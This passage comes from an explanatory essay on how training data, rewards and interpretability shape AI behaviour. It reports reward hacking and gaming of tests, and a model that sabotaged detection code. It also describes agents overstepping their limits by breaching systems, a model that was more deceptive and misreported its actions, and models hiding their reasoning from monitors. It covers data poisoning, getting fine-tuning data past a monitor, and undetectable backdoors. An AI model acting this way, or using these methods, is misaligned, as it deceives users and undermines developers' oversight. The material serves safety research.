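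Developers can weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists. When Souly's team continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that had worked almost every time gradually became less reliable. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they had too few cases to say why.

### Why reading the examples isn't enough

Filtering works well for knowledge partly because a text that teaches virology is usually about virology. A developer might hope to shape conduct the same way, by removing examples that show something bad.

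Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, stress-tested this kind of screening at Anthropic. They had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples meant to corrupt a small research model's behaviour while getting past a monitor similar to the ones the company uses. Claude could test its examples against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since few attackers could practise against a company's own monitor, and the company has other defences. But it shows that data can pass such a monitor and still teach harmful behaviour.

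Screening training data can fail even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits in Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the current date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Filtering the fine-tuning data often failed to remove such traits. For date confusion and blackmail, the researchers found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Much of the trait evidently came from the model that had written the original answers, and the remaining examples were enough to pass it on. The researchers don't know which features of the data carry it.

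Training data can be entirely correct and still have strange effects. Clarke's team instructed a Qwen model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The student now answered in German to most prompts that mentioned Michael, and in English to all others. The table shows this and two similar experiments.

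| What the student could learn | Trained on the poisoned data | Trained with clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| To answer Michael in German | 0% | 72% |
| To answer Michael like someone from the 19th century, after training on old-fashioned bird names | 8% | 72% |
| To read any digit with a white patch in the corner as a 7 | 10% | 61% |

In the last experiment, a small image network trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The training set also included ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the right labels. The figures show how often the trained network classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. The clean examples were 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4. Adding them made the network much worse at classifying patched digits, even though a person checking them would have found no mistakes.

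Clarke's team explains this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the student can associate German with either, and it tends to pick the task. In the clean lists the task occurs without German, which leaves only the name. On prompts with the name, the student shows a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

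of the teacher's trait. Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the response to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, don't raise it at all. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data did in fact bring the German answers back to 0%.

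The effect can also undermine a known safeguard. When developers have to train on examples of cheating, they can limit the damage with a prompt that asks for the cheating, much like the stated purpose in Betley's control. After training on such examples alone, Clarke's student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before any training. When four fifths of the examples were harmless answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the prompt that asks for cheating but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

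These experiments used small models, and in other studies clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. This variation makes training data hard to judge by inspection, because an example's effect depends on the other examples, the starting weights and the training method, none of which an inspector can see in the example. A developer can train the model and test it, but the tests have to include the right prompts. Clarke's team knew to try the name Michael, but someone who received only the finished model would have to try names until one produced an answer in German.

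## What the loss or reward fixes

Two developers can train the same network on the same data and get different behaviour, because they score its outputs differently. Suppose both have records of thousands of mornings with a red sky, 70% of which turned rainy. One developer has the network output a probability p of rain and uses the same kind of loss as microgpt. The average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

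which is lowest at p = 0.7. The other has the network predict rain with probability p and dry weather otherwise, and gives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. So one network learns to give a 70% chance of rain after a red sky, and the other learns to predict rain every time. Both developers can work this out before training starts, as long as training gets close to the best possible score. But neither formula has any bearing on what the networks will output for a green sky.

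### How a reward changes the weights

A loss usually needs a right answer for every example. A reward only needs some way to score whatever the network produces, and the scorer can be a person, a test program or another network. The average reward of a policy is

J(w) = Σ p(a) · R(a),

where the sum covers every possible output a, p(a) is its probability under the weights w, and R(a) is its reward. Only p depends on the weights, and the slope of p equals p times the slope of ln p, so

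∂J/∂w = Σ p(a) · R(a) · ∂ln p(a)/∂w.

This is an average over the policy's own outputs, which makes it easy to estimate. The training program lets the network produce an output, scores it, and takes the step

w ← w + η · (R(a) − b) · ∂ln p(a)/∂w.

Here b is a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. It makes the steps less noisy without changing their average direction. Such methods are called policy gradient methods, and the PPO algorithm from the game experiments is a refined version.

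Suppose a language model attempts a sum eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for the two right attempts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. The step makes every token in the right attempts more likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer. If both right attempts opened with "Great question!" and the wrong ones didn't, that opening becomes more likely too. Over many problems, most such coincidences cancel out, but a habit that correlates even slightly with higher reward will keep becoming more common.

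The reward affects only the size and direction of each weight update, and none of the weights has to represent the reward. This is why the slot machine network kept pulling the arm that used to pay.

### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Some alignment researchers think it is wrong to describe a trained policy as trying to get as much reward as possible, which is how textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it drops rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that result, such as recognising a crushed can and closing the gripper around it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But if it never pressed the button during training, no update has strengthened button-pressing, and there is no particular reason to expect the robot to start.

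Selecting policies for high reward doesn't guarantee that they pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, a robot that goes to red objects earns as much as one that goes to the bin. Theorems showing that certain algorithms end up with the highest-reward policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which a real robot can't safely do because it would soon drive down the stairs.

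Critics of this view point out that the reward and the task rarely match exactly. If a grader sometimes accepts a confident wrong answer, a policy that aims for a high score will get more reward than one that aims to be correct, and gradient descent will tend to favour it. A milder criticism is that a policy could end up pursuing the task, the reward or some mixture, and nobody can reliably predict which. Others object that researchers had long distinguished the score a developer writes from the goal a policy ends up with.

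One argument for the view that policies don't pursue reward is weaker for language models. The cleaning robot starts with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about grading, tests and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. If it already produces reasoning about what a grader will reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. The main proponent of that view accepted this in 2025 and now regards the question as an experimental one.

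The two views predict different behaviour when reward no longer depends on doing the task. Suppose a developer has trained a model to write programs that pass hidden tests, then tells it that today's tests accept any program that prints "OK". A policy that pursues the task still writes a proper program, while one that pursues reward writes a program that just prints "OK". If the developer instead says that nobody will score the work, the task-seeking policy still writes a proper program, but the reward-seeking one has no reason to make an effort. When the tests reward exactly what the developer wants, both policies behave the same way, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

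### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is the best-known demonstration that a policy can pursue something other than what earned it reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The network received a reward for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

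The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in training, and the network had learned something closer to "get to the end". If the network had just been bad at unfamiliar levels, the character would have fallen into pits.

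The character missed the coin much less often when Langosco's team placed it at random in as few as 2% of the training levels. The reward was the same, but a policy that ignored the coin would now sometimes lose reward. This fix works if the developer knows which two things to separate. In CoinRun that is obvious in hindsight, since the game contains little besides a coin, some obstacles and a wall at the end.

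*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, explores another remedy, letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. But the agent has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and a network that has learned to run right may not detect anything unusual about a level with the coin in the middle.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

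OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. This caused little concern until GPT-5.4, which mentioned such creatures far more often.

At the time, ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

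The prompt could explain part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

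Even a small preference can have a large effect over a long training run. Suppose 1% of a model's playful answers mention a goblin, and the grader scores those answers 0.1 higher on average. If one weight w sets the probability p by the same formula as in the slot machine, the average step is

η · p(1 − p) · 0.1.

With η = 1, the share takes about 510 steps to rise from 1% to 2%, but only another 570 to reach 50%. Growth is slow at first because the model seldom produces a goblin for the grader to score. A developer who checks only during this early stage would see the quirk only rarely.

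The model received the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. This is less surprising given that the same weights produce the text in both cases. Let g be the list of slopes showing how each weight affects the score of the word "goblin" under the Nerdy prompt, and h the same list for an ordinary prompt. A step of size η along g raises the Nerdy score by η(g·g) and the ordinary score by η(g·h). For example, if g = (1, 2) and h = (2, 1), the increases are 5η and 4η. The habit would stay within the Nerdy personality only if g·h were close to zero, and nothing in the training required that.

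This would also explain the similar proportions. If a score rises by 0.7 under both prompts, the rate of goblins roughly doubles under each, as long as it is still low, even if it started far higher under one than the other.

Later training may have spread the habit further. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own outputs, and OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

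The company used three levers to repair the problem, with mixed results.

| Lever | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time settings | Retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often without ever having had the personality |
| Reward | Removed the signal that favoured creature words | Too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training |
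| Training data | Filtered out examples with creature words | Also too late for GPT-5.5 |
| Run-time settings | Told GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions to avoid goblins | Users can delete the instruction with a short command |

Goblins are also unusually easy to detect, because anyone can search for the word. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, the same process could make overconfidence more common across all the model's conversations, and this would be harder to detect because there is no single word to search for.

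### Rewards that a program can check

Rewards are most useful where a program can check whether the model succeeded. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, showing that the company could scale up reinforcement learning for models that write out their reasoning. Three years later, such models operate computers and carry out research projects. Pachocki says that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and he thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it chose to focus on that.

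So a developer who can write a good check has a fairly dependable way to raise skill. Good checks are hard to write, even when the thing being checked is a computer program. For example, a program can find out whether a list contains the same number twice by comparing every pair. This takes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 numbers, but 500 billion for a million numbers, or more than eight minutes at a billion comparisons per second. Sorting the list first reduces the million-number case to around 20 million steps. A test with a short list will accept the slow program as well as the fast one.

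Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used this to study how the strictness of a reward affects what a model learns. They trained language models on programming contest problems with the rewards

Rₖ = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ, and 0 otherwise,

for k from 2 to 6, plus a strictest version with all the tests. These rewards are nested, meaning that any program that earns a strict one also earns all the looser ones. One might expect the trained policies to be nested as well, so that a model trained on strict tests solves everything that a model trained on loose tests solves, and more.

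The researchers evaluated all the models on the full set of tests. On hard problems, models trained with loose rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and models trained with strict rewards wrote more that crashed or gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. These results held whether the models only reasoned, could run Python code along the way, or worked in a terminal with access to files.

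Models with 32 billion weights showed the trade-off only on hard problems, while a model with 7 billion already showed it on medium ones. The trade-off therefore seems to arise when problems are near the limit of what a model can do. On such problems, pushing the model towards faster algorithms apparently leads it to attempt programs it can't quite get right.

A slow program may also contain a bug that the time limit hides, which would make the loosely trained models look more accurate than they were. Zheng and colleagues gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run, and had a language model judge the ones that still didn't finish. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of these failures as wrong answers, and the trade-off remained. Tightening the test changed the mix of failures without getting more hard problems solved. The experiments cover only contest programming, but they suggest that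 a stricter test may not improve a model in every respect.

### Cheating on tests and what it teaches

A model can also exploit a flaw in the check to earn a high reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For instance, some test programs check only whether the code finished without reporting an error, so a model can pass by making its code exit early with a success signal.

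In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated what else a model learns when training rewards such tricks. They first trained a model on documents describing several of them, then had it practise on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks worked there. The model learned to cheat, as intended. At about the same time, it became more likely to misbehave in ways the reward had never covered, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

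This spread of misconduct resembles what happened when Betley's team fine-tuned models on insecure code, except that here the model produced the bad examples itself and training rewarded them. Standard safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

Changing the prompt worked better. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The tests and rewards were the same in both versions. MacDiarmid's team suggest that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate itself with bad conduct in general, and that permission breaks this association.

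This repair takes little effort and doesn't require finding every flaw in every test. But it doesn't stop the cheating, and Clarke's team found that adding harmless examples under ordinary prompts can undermine the repair.

### Two ways of training good conduct

Developers also use rewards to train conduct directly. No program can check whether an answer is considerate or honest, so another AI usually judges the model's actions against a written description of how it should behave, and the training program rewards the model based on that judgment. Pachocki calls this "very effective in the average case" and a core part of how companies make modern assistants. Rewards based on people's preferences were also key to early assistants. This kind of training is a large part of why a chatbot asked to summarise a contract uses a friendly tone, keeps to a sensible length and pays attention to the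 request.

According to Pachocki, the weakness is that the judge can only reward good conduct in situations that come up in training, and for everything else the developer relies on the model to generalise. For example, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Pachocki adds that the agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

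Developers can instead draw on what a model has already learned from its pretraining text. They can write training documents that encourage good conduct, or train the model to take on the character of a well-behaved assistant. Kutasov's team at Anthropic did this with their stories and constitution documents. A model with suitable values might then act well in situations that no judge scored.

Pachocki argues that later training can undermine this approach. If developers then reward a model for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound principled but favor whatever achieves the goal. Suppose a task is so hard that the model succeeds only in the few attempts where it rationalizes using a password it happened to find. The policy gradient then strengthens the reasoning in those attempts, including the rationalization.

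There is less evidence for this. Pachocki thinks that recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model were probably an example, but cites no experiment that isolates the cause. Kutasov's results are some evidence against it, since the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. But that training may not have put the same pressure on the model, and the essay is about objectives hard enough that bending a principle helps the model achieve them.

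If both criticisms are right, combining the methods helps only to a degree. Good values from pretraining could cover the situations that the judge misses, but the rewards for hard tasks would gradually weaken those values in the same situations. OpenAI invests in both methods and in combinations of them. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that such progress may not keep up with growth in the models' general ability.

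Developers can also choose to leave something out of the reward. OpenAI tries to score only its models' results, not the reasoning they write before they answer. A model that gets no reward for respectable-sounding reasoning has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there, so the company can read the reasoning for warning signs. Pachocki considers this extremely important but says OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company often has to score those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

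Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, a developer can train for good conduct but has to test the model to find out how far the training carried over. The essay therefore calls the ability to test arguably even more important than the training methods.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. It had already introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before its staff can use them. The standard for public release was higher, and in late September OpenAI announced that Astra had not met it.

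Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the test results. The model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it told them about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than the previous model and sometimes didn't accurately disclose its actions. According to Ray, it also went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

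OpenAI hasn't said which part of the training caused this. The improvement and the failures may be connected. A reward for finished work discourages a model from giving up early, but unless the grader notices, it also favours a model that finishes by taking actions the user never authorised, or that reports a job as done when it isn't.

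## What reading the weights reveals

OpenAI can print out every weight of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it decided not to release. Those numbers and the code that uses them determine what the model would do in any situation. People who study AI risk have argued since 2023 about how much this helps.

### The white-box dispute

Engineers call a system a black box if they can see only what goes in and what comes out, and a white box if they can also see inside. In the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that human brains are black boxes and neural networks are white boxes. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, so parents have to shape a child through examples, rewards and punishments. A developer, by contrast, can read and overwrite every number in a network with almost no effort.

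The argument relies mainly on gradient descent, which Belrose considers almost impossible to trick. The gradient has a slope for every weight, so anything that affects the score also affects the training step. If a network were secretly planning to kill its developer, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, because the plan does nothing to improve the score and training favours the simplest solution that performs well. In a later essay, *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Quintin Pope added that developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the network each time, which psychologists can't do with human volunteers. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

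The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he suggests that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and accept two facts. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if the model reliably answers some prompt with "apple", it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can usually work out why fairly quickly.

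Neither side really disputes the first fact, and they differ mostly in degree on the second. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected a fairly rigorous set of tools for such questions in less than ten years. The two sides do disagree about whether a developer needs the explanation. Belrose replied to Byrnes that the optimistic argument holds for almost any AI whose developers use white-box optimization to align it. On this view, a developer can control a network without understanding it, because gradient descent finds the necessary changes.

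Sam Marks, who commented on Byrnes's essay, agreed that developers have advantages over parents and that gradient descent makes it harder for a network to keep habits that don't help its score. But the effect depends on what the score rewards. If people score the answers, training may favour answers that look good to them over answers that are good. Deceiving the evaluators then improves the score, and gradient descent will strengthen the deception throughout the network.

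Gradient descent also has no effect on parts of a network that training never uses. Suppose a neuron computes relu(z), and z is negative for every training example. Its output is then zero on all of them and stays zero if its weights change slightly, so the slopes for those weights are zero too. An unusual prompt might still make z positive. Such a neuron is unlikely to hold anything as elaborate as a plan by accident, but an attacker or an earlier round of training could have put something there. Souly's team found that backdoors did fade during further training on clean text, but only gradually.

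*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of AI, describes trained AI systems as "grown rather than crafted". They think developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing anything about winter, because ancestors with that instinct survived more often. Training similarly amplifies whatever raises the score, and the data often doesn't distinguish "help the user" from "make the user say that you helped".

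Belrose rejects the analogy with evolution, and Marks finds it misleading in many respects. But developers also talk about growing their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, quotes co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He also admits that nobody knows precisely why a model picks one word over another.

Some critics accept that researchers could eventually understand networks, but expect this to come too late. Someone who learns how a network works may first notice redundant computation, and use that insight to build a more capable network before anyone knows how to align it. First theories also often fail in untested conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Physicists could correct the theory afterwards, but the critics doubt that the developers of an AI much smarter than people would get a second attempt.

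### Features and circuits

Researchers' progress is easier to judge by comparison with a system that people built by hand. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, makes this comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what any number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed it.

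Interpretability researchers try to understand how trained networks work. Most of them study activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input, because these are easier to interpret than the weights that produce them. A researcher might run a network on a large amount of text, collect the passages that activate one neuron most strongly, and use what they have in common to guess what the neuron responds to. The researcher then tests the guess by predicting how the neuron will respond to new text, or by switching it off and seeing what changes.

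In late 2024, the research lab Transluce investigated why chatbots often claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The lab had recorded what activates each artificial neuron in a small language model and had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model answered the question wrongly, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial.

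For years, single neurons seemed a poor place to look. One famous neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations:

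d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the matching entries of d and adds the products. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the results for the three concepts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A relu turns the negative results into zero, leaving only the result for the first concept. The scheme works well as long as few concepts occur together. But the first neuron is active, either positively or negatively, for all three concepts, so a researcher can't interpret it as standing for just one of them.

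Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to undo the mixing. It turns the list of activations a into a much longer list f of features, from which it has to reconstruct a. Its loss is

‖a − Df‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ,

where D is a table of trained weights, no entry of f can be negative, and λ sets how strongly the loss discourages active features. The second term pushes most features to zero for any given input, and those that remain are often easier to describe than neurons. Large language models yield millions of them.

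A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, describe a second step, finding the circuits through which features affect one another and produce the output. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and some of what the researchers saw came from their tools rather than the model.

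### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first introduced superposition, and now thinks the field misread it. Each neuron has two poles, because positive and negative activations can do different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

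Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Better tools and better architectures each explain some of the difference. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network. When Cammarata trained versions with more modern architectures, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

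Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have developed those responses step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its figures preliminary. The figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three.

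Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced directly through neurons needed no more neurons than circuits traced through a sparse autoencoder needed features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across the study's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

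When researchers tried to make models answer factual questions wrongly, they usually had to alter many neurons. Most of those neurons represented ideas connected with the fact, so a researcher can trace how the model recalls it but cannot look it up in a single place.

Even when individual neurons are readable, an explanation built from them can be too long to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons available for each token in each layer of one model, which raised the loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

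A description of a neuron based on ordinary text may not hold for a very unusual prompt, where the neuron might matter most. This limitation is important because, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, people wanted interpretability in order to anticipate bad behaviour in untested situations.

In a July 2026 paper, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied representations that a model can put into words. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. If a plan has to pass through that small set, a developer could look for it there. A habit such as a slight preference for goblins might belong to the automatic processing and never appear in the small set. Even the small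 set is a lot to read, because the paper's method produces more text about a model's workings than the model itself generates.

These methods are already useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They could help an auditor find behaviour that fine-tuning had hidden in a model by comparing its neurons with those of the original. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

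Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a full account of how networks operate. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that developers can rely less on what models write down, as Pachocki also says of OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is the need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, wrote in September that auditing models is "starting to get really hard" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and that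 keeping up will require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Audits from the weights alone

Most of this research runs the network and watches its activations. An auditor who could judge a network from its weights, without running it, wouldn't have to guess which prompts to try and would be safer if the network might do damage. Takehi's team at MIT suggested that language models might be able to do this, and the Turing Institute group tested the idea.

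Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks trained to play games. Each model named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models had been using information in the weights.

They were mostly reading the first layer. Each input to these networks records whether one type of object, such as the player or an obstacle, is on one square of a 10×10 board. If an object never appears on some square during training, that input is always zero, so the gradient for its weights is also zero and they keep their small starting values. The large weights therefore show where each object has been. Without help from an AI, a person can plot them as a heatmap and see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

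The group then trained networks on new games to test what Astra could identify beyond the map. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra named the game in all three runs and found its nine holes, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, a falling asteroid has to dodge a spaceship's bullets and hit the ship. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger each time. In a third game, the up and down actions fire shots instead of moving the player, which Astra identified in one run of three.

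This is a serious gap because an auditor would care most about what the actions do. The networks were also tiny and had labelled inputs. For a more realistic test, the group trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them to write gibberish after a keyword. Astra received the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as text and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

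| Task for Astra | Correct | Chance of doing this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Find the model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Find the add-on that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Find the add-on with a hidden backdoor | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning | 89%, or 43% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because Astra relied on the same clue in every run. A few rare tokens had weights that had changed in the poisoned model but still had their random starting values in the clean one. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but they were probably part of the gibberish, which the group had drawn from the whole vocabulary. A poison with an ordinary-looking output might therefore leave no such clue. The model poisoned later started as a copy of the clean one and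 differed from it only by small changes spread over all the weights.

Astra never found the trigger for any backdoor or described what the harmful models did. It also had two advantages that auditors often lack: the information that one of the two models was bad, and a clean one for comparison.

Reading can go further when the network is small enough. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a DeepSeek model networks of 1,218 weights each that play a simple game over many rounds. In 62 of 66 replies, the model recovered the exact rules the network followed, including every reply about a network trained by gradient descent. However, a simple search that read no weights also recovered the rules of all eight networks it was tested on, by trying 256 sequences of moves and watching the responses.

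The DeepSeek model did much worse at finding faults. Crayton altered one of a network's choices and asked the model in which round the network would first go wrong. Only 5 of 18 replies were right, even though the model had been told there was a fault and given every weight.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may find backdoors that Astra missed, but some may be undetectable by any practical tool. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a network for loan decisions. The contractor wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

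One way to hide a backdoor in a network that approves loans is to build in a check for a digital signature. A signature is a string of digits that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If certain digits of an application form a valid signature, the network approves the loan. A bank that only tests the network can't find such an application in any reasonable time, because that would mean forging a signature. The proof of this assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as does most internet security. But if the bank examines the weights, it may notice the signature check.

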